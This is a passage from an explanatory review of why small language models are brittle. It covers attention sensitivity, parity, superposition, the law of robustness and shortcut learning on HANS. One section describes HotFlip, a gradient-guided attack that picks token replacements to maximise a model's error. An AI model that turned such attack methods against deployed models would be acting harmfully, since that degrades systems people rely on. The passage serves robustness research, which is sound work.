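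In practice, *θ* often stays near the maximum. Emadi followed three 774-million-parameter models through early training. Their attention became much more concentrated, yet the median *θ* was at least 0.995 in every layer sampled. A minority of positions, however, became much less sensitive.

None of this shows that transformers have to be brittle. The formula limits softmax's sensitivity to the same maximum for a text of any length. But a change in the input reaches the scores through matrices learned in training, and Emadi's bound for the whole attention step grows with the size of those matrices. Two models with the same softmax function can therefore respond very differently to a typo.

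Stacking layers makes prediction harder still. Suppose one layer multiplies a disturbance by 1.5 and the next multiplies it by 0.5. Together they shrink it to three quarters of its size, but someone who knew only that neither layer multiplies a disturbance by more than 1.5 would have to allow for growth to 2.25 times. Emadi uses a similar chain to show that effects can cancel between layers, and has withdrawn earlier claims about depth after reviewers found an error in the derivation. The formula also describes tiny changes in the scores, whereas a typo swaps whole embeddings. Even a large disturbance does no harm if the model still ranks the right answer first.

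### When transformers react too little

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies tasks whose input is a string of *n* zeros and ones. A task's sensitivity for a given string is the number of digits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length *n*.

The extreme case is parity, which means deciding whether a string of *n* binary digits has an even number of ones. Flipping any digit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is *n*. The average sensitivity is 1 for reporting the first digit, and it grows roughly as the square root of *n* for deciding whether ones are in the majority.

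A transformer can compute parity, but Hahn and Rofin proved that it needs finely tuned parameters to do so. If someone nudges the parameters in a random direction, the average squared change in the output on very long inputs is at least about

average sensitivity ÷ 2*n*

however small the nudge. For parity this is one half at any length, while for the other two tasks it shrinks towards zero as the input grows. Training moves the parameters in small steps, so it is unlikely to find such an isolated solution. The experiments agree with the proof: on inputs of 4 to 30 digits, solutions for parity became steadily more fragile with length, and solutions for the easier tasks hardly did.

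Good settings for parity exist, but ordinary training has great difficulty finding them. The design matters, because recurrent networks, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, learn parity easily. Transformers can learn it too if they write down the running answer after each digit, since each step then depends on only two values. The proof covers encoders such as BERT, but Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same holds for decoders, the kind that writes text.

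In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for decoders. For any tolerance, there is some fraction of the tokens that one can change, in a text of any length, without moving the output probabilities by more than that tolerance, as long as the last token stays the same. They call this property continuity. The result applies if the numbers that encode each token's position stay within fixed limits, as they do in several standard designs.

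A second result, isolation, follows from the first. If a model confidently continues an endless row of zeros, it cannot also learn to continue every row of zeros with a one at regular intervals. Beyond some interval, the ones are too rare to affect its prediction.

Pasten and colleagues looked for these effects in real models. When they changed one digit in a row of 190 zeros, no model changed its next token in any of 100 trials. They also asked models whether 100 short Python functions would compile, showing each function in a correct version and a version with one wrong token. The answer should always change between versions, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in only 21% of cases, and phi-4 never did. Larger Gemma 3 models changed theirs more often than smaller ones. The theorem doesn't specify how small a change must be, so the models may have missed the errors for other reasons.

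These failures, like treating the invented drug dimicillin as a real antibiotic, are the reverse of brittleness. Continuity should protect a model against a few typos in a long prompt. It offers less protection near the end of the prompt, where Pasten and colleagues found that changes had the most effect. That may be one reason quotation marks around the prompt did so much damage in Romanou and colleagues' tests. The damage varied a lot, though, between models of the same family.

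### Steady on average, wrong on chosen inputs

A model that copes with random changes can still be easy to attack, and an election shows why. Suppose one side wins by 60 votes to 41. Switching ten votes at random reverses the result only about once in 250 attempts, because all ten have to come from the winning side. Someone who can choose which votes to switch will succeed every time. The majority rule is fairly insensitive on average, as Hahn and Rofin's measure shows, but a deliberate search finds the changes that all favour the losing side.

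In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of chosen and random token replacements on four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, all with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. They chose the replacements with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to estimate how each possible replacement at a given position would affect the model's error. HotFlip uses these estimates to shortlist 50 tokens, then tries each one and keeps whichever raises the error most. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions.

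HotFlip did more damage than random token replacement in all six models. In the smallest GPT-2, using HotFlip to replace up to 5% of the tokens changed about 25% of the text the model then generated, compared with 18% for random replacement. At 30%, the figures were 64% and 57%. HotFlip chose the replacement tokens but not their positions, which were random, so an attack that also chose the positions would probably do more damage.

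### How the damage spreads

Chan and colleagues also compared the smallest GPT-2's activations for clean text with those for text altered in six ways, across the model's layers. Typos and random characters changed the activations most, while shuffling a stretch of tokens left them fairly similar. Part of this difference comes from the method, because when a typo adds a token, all the later tokens shift and the comparison matches up different words.

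The rates are also hard to compare. Typos in 5% of characters changed about 51% of the model's output, and replacing 5% of words changed about 21%. But when 5% of characters have typos, nearly a quarter of five-letter words contain at least one, so the typos affected far more of the text.

Chan and colleagues used activation patching to find which parts of the model pass the damage on. They ran the model on text with tokens randomly replaced or shuffled, replaced the output of one attention head (one of the units in each layer that attend to tokens) with its output on clean text, and measured how much the model recovered. They did this for all 144 heads. Recovery tended to be greatest for heads that copy, meaning those that make the model more likely to output the tokens they attend to. The correlation between recovery and copying was 0.73 for replaced tokens and 0.51 for shuffled ones, after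 controlling for each head's layer and overall strength.

A head that copies tokens would plausibly copy wrong ones too. Something similar may have happened in the coding tests described earlier, when larger models copied broken words into their programs. However, the correlation does not prove that copying causes the damage, and a useful language model also needs to copy.

### What a different design would leave unsolved

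Adding a recurrent memory or writing out intermediate steps can remove the difficulty with parity. A different tokeniser only reduces the harm from typos, and would probably do little about shortcuts such as relying on drug-name endings. Mo and colleagues checked whether their models relied more on the ending when the tokeniser split a name awkwardly. For each drug, they measured how far the tokens departed from a clean break between stem and ending, and how many extra tokens the split produced. Neither measure was significantly correlated with reliance on the ending in any of three 7-billion-parameter models or in either question format. A byte-level model could learn the same shortcut, because its input would still contain the letters "-cillin".

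Training can also erase differences between designs. Tao and colleagues deleted words from the input of eight transformer encoders with different internal designs and pretraining methods. The models' scores declined at very different rates, from 2.1 to 9.7 (higher means faster). Tao and colleagues then trained all eight in the same way to give related sentences similar representations, and every rate fell to between 1.41 and 1.57. With corrupted characters, the same training removed only some of the differences between the models, as one would expect if their tokenisers caused the rest.

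Those eight models are all transformers, so testing them cannot show how less similar designs would behave. Two of the main alternatives are state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text much as recurrent networks do, and diffusion language models, which fill in or revise many tokens at once. Either kind can use subword tokens, and "ampicilin" would then still break into unfamiliar pieces. A fair comparison with a transformer would need the same training text, tokeniser and number of parameters, as well as a search for harmful inputs.

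## Do small models lack the capacity to be robust?

Nobody has shown that small language models are too small to be robust. One theorem suggests they might be, since it proves that under certain conditions a model needs far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than just to fit it. But most language models probably don't meet those conditions, and the theorem is about worst-case failures, not ordinary typos. Other work proposes that a narrow network may be vulnerable because it stores many concepts in overlapping form, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps. This happens in tiny networks, but the evidence from larger ones is mixed.

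### The law of robustness

A model's Lipschitz constant is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. If the constant is 10, moving an input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.1. A small constant therefore limits the effect of any small perturbation, while a large one means that the output changes steeply near some inputs, which an attacker can look for.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant. Suppose that a model has *p* parameters and learns from *n* examples, each of which is a list of *d* numbers with a label. The labels contain random noise with variance *σ*². If the model's average squared error on these examples is *σ*² − *ε* or less, then with high probability

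Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly (*ε*/*σ*) × √(*nd*/*p*)

where "roughly" covers constants and logarithmic factors. Someone who knew the true pattern perfectly would still have an average error of about *σ*², because of the noise. A model with a lower error than that must have fitted some of the noise as well.

With 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each, *nd* is a million. If we ignore the factor *ε*/*σ*, the bound for a model with 10,000 parameters is √100, or 10. It falls to 5 with 40,000 parameters and to 1 with a million. So a model needs only about *n* parameters to fit the data, but about *nd* to fit it smoothly.

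The proof relies on a property of the inputs called isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows data with several such clusters. A nearly constant function is very unlikely to match random noise, and for a single function with Lipschitz constant *L* the chance is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent about exp(*p*) noticeably different functions, so there is a reasonable chance that one of them fits only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*². Rearranging gives *L* ≥ √(*nd*/*p*).

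This count of functions assumes that the parameters are limited in size and that a small change in them has a limited effect on the output. The size limit is realistic, and Bubeck and Sellke found that three-layer networks can violate the law without it. For two-layer networks, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without the size limit, but with a bound that is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

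The bound is close to the best possible. If the examples are far enough apart, a model with *n*(*d* + 1) parameters can keep the Lipschitz constant small by storing each example's *d* coordinates and label and placing a smooth bump at each example. But extra parameters lower the bound, not necessarily the constant itself, so a large model isn't guaranteed to be smooth.

Bubeck and Sellke also tried the law on real images, in a comparison that they call highly speculative. MNIST is a set of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Each has 784 pixels, but the pictures vary in far fewer independent ways, perhaps 15 to 150. For that range, the law requires between one and ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by another team, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around three million. Three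 million is within the law's range and far above the 60,000 given by the old rule of thumb of one parameter per example.

### Why the law transfers loosely to language models

The law measures changes as distances, but text can't change by a small distance because even a typo replaces whole embeddings. Research on language models therefore tends to define robustness over sequences of tokens, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) does.

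The Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for a transformer, since attention in general does not have a finite one, and a lower bound on an infinite quantity is uninformative. Even when the constant is finite, doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles it without changing any answers. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by measuring the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. It proves that a classifier with about *n* parameters that fits *n* noisy examples must have a small average distance, and that a large average distance requires about *nd* parameters. Its experiments cover only small image networks, where the distance grew with width before levelling off.

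Nobody knows whether text satisfies isoperimetry, and the case for size is weaker without it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other kinds of data. According to *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), one result is that for any data within a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant must grow at least as fast as *n*^(1/*d*), where *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the number of dimensions. That bound does not depend on the number of parameters, and it hardly grows with *n* when *d* is large. For a billion examples in 1,000 dimensions, it is about 1.02.

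The law also applies only when a model fits the noise in its training data. Von Berg and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that large language models have enough capacity to fit their training data almost perfectly. Small models seem unlikely to do so in pretraining, because they are typically trained on many more tokens than they have parameters and still predict those tokens imperfectly. A near-perfect fit is more plausible in fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled examples, where the parameters greatly outnumber the examples.

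Suppose we fine-tune a classifier of about BERT's size, with 100 million parameters, on 10,000 labelled sentences. If sentences vary in 1,000 independent ways, *nd* is ten million and the bound is about 0.3, which is no obstacle to robustness. If they vary in 100,000 ways, *nd* is a billion and the bound is about 3.2, so the model must be fairly steep somewhere. With four billion parameters, the bound would be 0.5 even in the second case. The law might therefore limit the robustness of older text classifiers but not of today's small language models. That depends on how many independent ways sentences vary, which nobody has measured.

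Finally, the law concerns only a function's steepest point. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data and still be extremely flat on average. Such a model would handle nearly all random changes and fail only when someone searches for a change that breaks it, so even where the law holds, it doesn't explain why small models fail on ordinary typos. The law also doesn't directly limit accuracy on new inputs that an attacker has altered. Bubeck and Sellke left that question open, and More and colleagues have so far connected the law to this kind of accuracy only for an idealised class of smooth functions.

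### Superposition as a mechanism

The law does not explain what goes wrong inside a network. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "mentions an antibiotic". The network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space and detects it from how far the activations extend along that direction.

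If two features have perpendicular directions, changing one leaves the reading of the other unchanged. But a 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Llama 3 8B has that width and chooses among more than 128,000 tokens, so some directions have to overlap. This usually does little harm, because only a few features are present in any one text and the network can learn to filter out weak readings.

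An attacker can make the weak readings add up. Suppose that 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature, so that raising any one of them by 1 raises the target's reading by 0.1. The attacker may make a perturbation of total length 0.5 and spreads it evenly:

- Each feature changes by 0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.05, because the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- Each change shifts the target by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.
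- All 100 together shift it by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5.

The target's reading moves as far as it would if the attacker had applied the whole perturbation directly to the target, even though the attacker never changed the target. If the 100 changes had random signs, most of them would cancel, and the typical shift would be only about 0.05.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that when features greatly outnumber dimensions, the squared overlap between them shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width. Making the network in the example four times as wide would therefore halve the overlap to 0.05 and the shift to 0.25. But a wider network may also store more features. The shift is the perturbation's length times the overlap times the square root of the number of interfering features, so with 400 of them it would be 0.5 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.5, the same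 as before the widening. Superposition therefore predicts that small models are easier to attack only if the number of interfering features grows more slowly than the width.

### Experiments that vary superposition

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vulnerability of the Anthropic team's toy network more than tripled as superposition formed. Two teams took up the idea in 2025.

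Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature appeared, because networks use more superposition when features are rare. They attacked each network with a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the data, which could have affected the comparison, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this would tend to hide the effect.

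They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy networks. In one pair of networks, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. So in the toy setting, superposition and robustness each affect the other.

For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second direction, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, networks that try to break activations down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, which suggests less superposition, though some other difference in those classifiers could also explain this. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a different measure and found that adversarial training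 does not always reduce the number of features, which can rise when the task is simple and the network has capacity to spare.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues controlled superposition more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in 2025). They trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence, and forced all the information through a bottleneck of two or five dimensions. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct under attack.

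| Bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Robust accuracy falls steeply as more classes share each dimension. More classes also make the task harder, so it helps to compare networks with similar numbers of classes. Robust accuracy is 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. Here a wider network is more robust, and the attacks have almost exactly the form expected from the overlaps.

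Stevinson and colleagues then added bottlenecks to vision transformers, which are transformers adapted to images. When they widened the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the overlaps shrank and had much less influence on the form of the attacks. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The attacks evidently exploited other weaknesses, perhaps superposition in earlier layers or something unrelated. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable but may not be necessary. Shi and colleagues regard its importance in deep networks in general as unresolved.

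Neither team tested a language model. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, but Shi and colleagues point out that this work measured only the final layer and treated each token as one feature. An attacker who works with text also has less freedom than the one in the worked example. Swapping a token changes many features at once by fixed amounts, so there may be no permitted swap that pushes 100 of them slightly in the right direction.

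### Must a robust model be less accurate?

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data no model, however large, can be both robust and highly accurate. Their argument uses a made-up data set similar to the one below, which has round numbers.

Each example belongs to one of two classes and has one strong cue and 900 weak ones. The strong cue indicates the right class 95% of the time, and a small perturbation cannot reverse it. Each weak cue averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak cue is almost useless, but averaging all 900 cuts the standard deviation to about 0.033, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

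If an attacker shifts every weak cue by 0.2 towards the wrong class, their average moves to the other side of zero, and a model that relies on it is right only 0.1% of the time. A model that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. A model can do much better than 95% on clean data only by using the weak cues, which the attacker can reverse. Making the network larger doesn't help, because it still can't distinguish the altered weak cues from genuine ones from the other class.

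Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real classes don't overlap like this. They found that in standard image collections, pictures from different classes are more than twice as far apart as the largest perturbation researchers usually allow. No altered picture could therefore have come from either of two classes, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist for those pictures. They attributed the accuracy lost in practice to the training methods.

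The reply seems right, but it shows only that a good classifier exists. New pictures could lie closer together than the ones measured. The classifier could also be very large. One way to build it is to store every training picture and give each new picture the label of the nearest stored one, which takes about *nd* numbers, as many as the law of robustness requires.

### What kind of limit these results support

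The law of robustness supports one of the three readings of "intrinsic", the claim about size, but only for worst-case failures and only for models that fit noise. It applies to networks of almost any design, so it is not evidence that transformers in particular are at fault. Developers often make small models by distillation, but this does not avoid the limit, because Bubeck and Sellke showed that learning from a larger network improves the bound by no more than a logarithmic factor. Stopping training once the error reaches the noise level may avoid it, because the model then never fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping made networks more robust.

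Superposition supports the size claim in the toy networks, where the bottleneck leaves too few dimensions for each feature to have a separate direction. In larger networks, it fits the training claim at least as well. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers without a bottleneck and increased the weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. The layer stayed 384 dimensions wide, but the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between the overlaps and the form of the attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training choices can therefore make features overlap even when the network has enough dimensions to separate them.

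The argument by Tsipras and colleagues would establish a stronger limit than any of the three readings, since no size, architecture or training could overcome it. The limit applies only where an altered input could belong to either class. By definition, a change that preserves a text's meaning doesn't create this ambiguity if the reader can still tell what the writer meant, so a model could in principle be right about both "ampicillin" and the misspelling "ampicilin". The limit does apply when a small change produces another valid input. Prednisone and prednisolone differ by two letters, and a model of any size that treated every two-letter difference as a typo would confuse two real drugs.

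## Does the brittleness come from training data and the training objective?

Much of the brittleness comes from the training data and objective, at least when a model relies on shortcuts. In the best-studied case, researchers removed most of the failure by adding examples to the training set, without changing the models' architecture or size. There is less evidence that training explains failures on typos and unusual phrasing. Size still matters because small models tend to lose skills they rarely use in training, though training those skills more often can sometimes compensate for small size.

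### Learning the wrong rule

The classic evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 pairs. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses to fit a given premise and label, and they often made a contradiction by adding a word such as "not" or "never". Habits like this leave patterns called annotation artefacts. In 2018, two teams showed that a classifier given only the hypothesis could beat chance by a wide margin. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran a similar test with a simple classifier that uses only the hypothesis's words and word pairs. It classified 54.3% of MNLI correctly, compared with 33% for guessing.

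McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were also using shortcuts based on overlap between the sentences. They built the HANS test, which has 30,000 pairs, to catch three of them:

- Lexical overlap: the hypothesis follows if all its words appear in the premise. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the hypothesis follows if it is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
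- Constituent: the hypothesis follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The shortcut gives the right answer in only half of the HANS pairs. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT. All four nearly always answered that the hypothesis followed, so they were almost perfect on the half where the shortcut works and mostly below 10% on the other. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on HANS pairs that only swapped subject and object. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so they probably weren't using the same shortcuts.

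Training on MNLI does little to discourage these rules. The dataset contains 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can label them correctly with a second shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, and retrained the same architectures. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order and so cannot tell some of the pairs apart. BERT's accuracy on MNLI did not fall (84.4%, against 84.1% before). For BERT, changing only the data removed the failure, which is inconsistent with both the size claim and the architecture claim.

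The added pairs came from the same templates as the test, though, and the improvement carried over unevenly to new kinds of sentence. When McCoy and colleagues left the passive sentences in which the hypothesis does follow out of training, BERT got 0% of them right. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the remaining passives, that a passive premise means "does not follow". On a separate set of comparisons between things such as animals, the extra data helped a lot with short sentences and a little with long ones. Architecture also mattered somewhat, since a model that takes each sentence's grammatical structure as input used two of the shortcuts less often than two other models trained on the same pairs.

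### What later models score

The first chat models did better than BERT on HANS, but not reliably. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them without task-specific training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers where each shortcut fails, and the average where the shortcuts work.

| Model | Overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails | Shortcuts work |
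|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 74 | 80 | 96 |
| Mistral 7B | 96 | 74 | 76 | 54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 46 | 25 | 70 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42 | 6 | 1 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B | 41 | 54 | 35 | 69 |

The last column suggests that Mistral often answers "does not follow" whatever the sentences are, although its other scores appear to match GPT-4's. Llama 2 models did not improve steadily as the number of parameters increased. Giving the 70-billion-parameter model three worked examples from MNLI made it far worse, and it scored 4% or less on all three kinds of failure. By contrast, *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that worked examples greatly helped Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS. Those examples seem to have come from each test's own data, which may explain the difference.

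The newest small models do much better. In Delaunay's tests, described earlier, every model with at least three billion parameters scored 89–94% overall on HANS.

Current models can evidently do the task without the cues, but they can still use them as shortcuts when the real evidence is missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models on new sentence pairs, some in MNLI's style and some free of its best-known cues. The models scored 93–98% on the cue-free pairs, and even the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reached 95%. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, the models kept 50–75% of their advantage over guessing on the MNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the cue-free ones. When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", the models kept more of that advantage on the cue-free pairs than on the MNLI-style ones.

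### When two rules fit equally well

The loss is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Two rules that fit the training examples equally well have the same loss.

Suppose a tiny model learns to recognise antibiotics from two clues: whether the drug treats bacterial infections (*a*) and whether its name ends in "-cillin" (*b*). Each clue is +1 for yes and −1 for no.

| Drug | *a* | *b* | Antibiotic? |
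|---|---|---|---|
| Ampicillin | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Amoxicillin | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Ibuprofen | −1 | −1 | No |
| Metformin | −1 | −1 | No |

The model computes a score, *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, and gives "antibiotic" a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score)). The loss is the average of −ln(probability of the right answer). Here are three possible settings of the weights:

- *w*₁ = 4, *w*₂ = 0, which is the intended rule
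- *w*₁ = 0, *w*₂ = 4, which is the shortcut
- *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = 2, which is a mixture

All three have a loss of 0.018, because *a* and *b* are equal in every row, so only the sum of the weights matters. They differ on azithromycin, an antibiotic without the ending (*a* = +1, *b* = −1). The intended rule gives "antibiotic" a probability of 98%, the shortcut gives 2% and the mixture gives 50%.

Since the solutions tie on loss, something else must determine which one training reaches. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical adjustments and training reaches the mixture. But if the ending is easier to detect, so that the network represents it as ±3 instead of ±1, *w*₂ grows three times as fast as *w*₁. When the loss reaches 0.018, the weights are 0.4 and 1.2, and azithromycin's probability is 4%.

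A counterexample in the training data raises the shortcut's loss above that of the intended rule, but only slightly if the counterexample is rare. The shortcut's loss rises to 0.82 if azithromycin is one example in five, but only to 0.022, barely above the intended rule's loss, if it is one in a thousand. Longer training can eventually make use of even that small difference.

Chance can also decide between rules that fit the training data equally well. In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of its final layer and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. A team at Google led by Alexander D'Amour found the same problem in many other uses of machine learning and named it underspecification, meaning that the training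 data and the usual test do not determine how the model will behave elsewhere. The HANS results also count against the view that BERT is too small or badly designed for HANS, since the run that scored 66% had the same size and design as the run that scored 0%.

### Changing the objective

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a number puzzle with the same kind of tie between two rules. In every training example, adding two to the first number gives the same answer as subtracting two from the second, as in *f*(5, 9) = 7. The test uses cases such as *f*(17, 5), where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning on 200 examples, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%.

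They then changed the objective. They showed the model each example three ways, which were alone, with a correct hint about which number to use, and with a misleading hint. Training lowered the loss in the first two cases and raised it in the third, so the model learned not to reach the answer through the wrong rule. On test questions without hints, the model now followed the intended rule 96–100% of the time. When training lowered the loss in all three cases instead, that figure varied from 60% to 96%. The model and the 200 puzzles were the same throughout, although the hints supplied information that the puzzles lacked.

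The method helped less on a more realistic task. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model to choose among five diagnoses, and some of the case notes included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time. They then tested the model with misleading suggestions. The new objective raised accuracy from 37% to 45%, but the model scored 68% on the same cases without a suggestion, so most of the brittleness remained.

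In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tried rebalancing the data. They had a language model propose possible shortcuts in MNLI, checked which ones a trained classifier used, and then trained on groups of examples in which those shortcuts no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.6 points, much less than McCoy and colleagues gained by adding training pairs built like those in HANS. BERT relied on nine of the ten shortcuts checked, and RoBERTa, a similar model with different pretraining, relied on six. Pretraining therefore affects which shortcuts a model picks up from the same fine-tuning data.

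### Patterns that really do predict the label

More data from the same source might not help if the fragile patterns hold there too. Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain such patterns, which are too faint for people to see but indicate the right class even in new photographs. They resemble the weak cues in the data set by Tsipras and colleagues, described earlier, which raise accuracy but which an attacker can reverse.

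Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and altered the image very slightly until the classifier chose that class.
3. They relabelled the image with the class they had picked. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs called ships and so on.
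4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new classifier got about 63% right, where guessing gives 10%. The visible content of the training images was unrelated to their labels, so the classifier must have learned from the faint alterations, and what it learned also worked on real photographs. In a stricter version, all images of the same class, such as dogs, received the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on visible content would then be systematically wrong, but the one trained on these images still scored about 44%.

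Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the faint patterns from the data. They rebuilt each photograph so that it kept only what an adversarially trained classifier responds to. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that withstood small attacks nearly half the time, whereas one trained on the original photographs almost never did. So changing the data can produce some robustness without changing the network or the objective. However, making those images required a classifier that was already robust. The experiment also doesn't rule out other causes of brittleness, such as the superposition discussed in the previous section.

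This explanation fits some failures on text better than others. Words like "not" in MNLI hypotheses are a close parallel, because they predict the label in new MNLI pairs as well as in the training set. More MNLI pairs would therefore reinforce the cue. But a reader can see the word "not", and an attacker can't alter a sentence invisibly. Swapping synonyms might reverse some statistical pattern that people don't notice, and a text version of the relabelling experiment could test this by training on sentences altered and relabelled in that way. The explanation fits typos less well. A model that fails on "ampicilin" has probably seen that spelling too rarely, rather than learned a useful pattern that links it to the wrong answer.

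### Statements unlike the training text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied how unfamiliar text affects models' internal activations. Earlier work had shown that a small classifier, called a probe, can often use these activations to classify a model's input statement as true or false. Haller and colleagues altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, translation and the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, then trained and tested new probes on each altered set. If a probe failed, the activations probably no longer separated true statements from false ones clearly.

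Unfamiliarity was measured by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −ln(probability) of a statement's tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly at first, but did steadily worse as perplexity rose. The decline was about as steep for exam questions that the model normally answers correctly.

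Small models did not decline more than large ones. Of the ten models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 70B declined most steeply and Gemma 3 4B least steeply. But when the researchers asked the Llama models directly whether each statement was true, the larger ones declined slightly less.

Haller and colleagues did not train any models, so they could not directly test whether different training text would help. They found that models did not learn topics with more familiar wording more robustly, and they take this as a sign that more text on a topic would do little. That seems too pessimistic, because a topic's average perplexity measures how typical its wording is, not how many different ways the training text states each fact, and this variety may be what matters. Unfamiliarity is also not the whole explanation, because translation into French or Spanish badly hurt the probes'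 performance without raising perplexity. There is some direct evidence that data help with typos, since the training on noisy text by Tao and colleagues, described earlier, nearly halved the effect of corrupted characters on a model's predictions.

### Why small models lose rare skills

If robustness depends on examples that are rare in the training data, small models may be at a disadvantage. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain this with a simplified model that has room for a fixed number of features. The best use of that room is to keep the features with the highest utility:

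utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature reduces the error on that task

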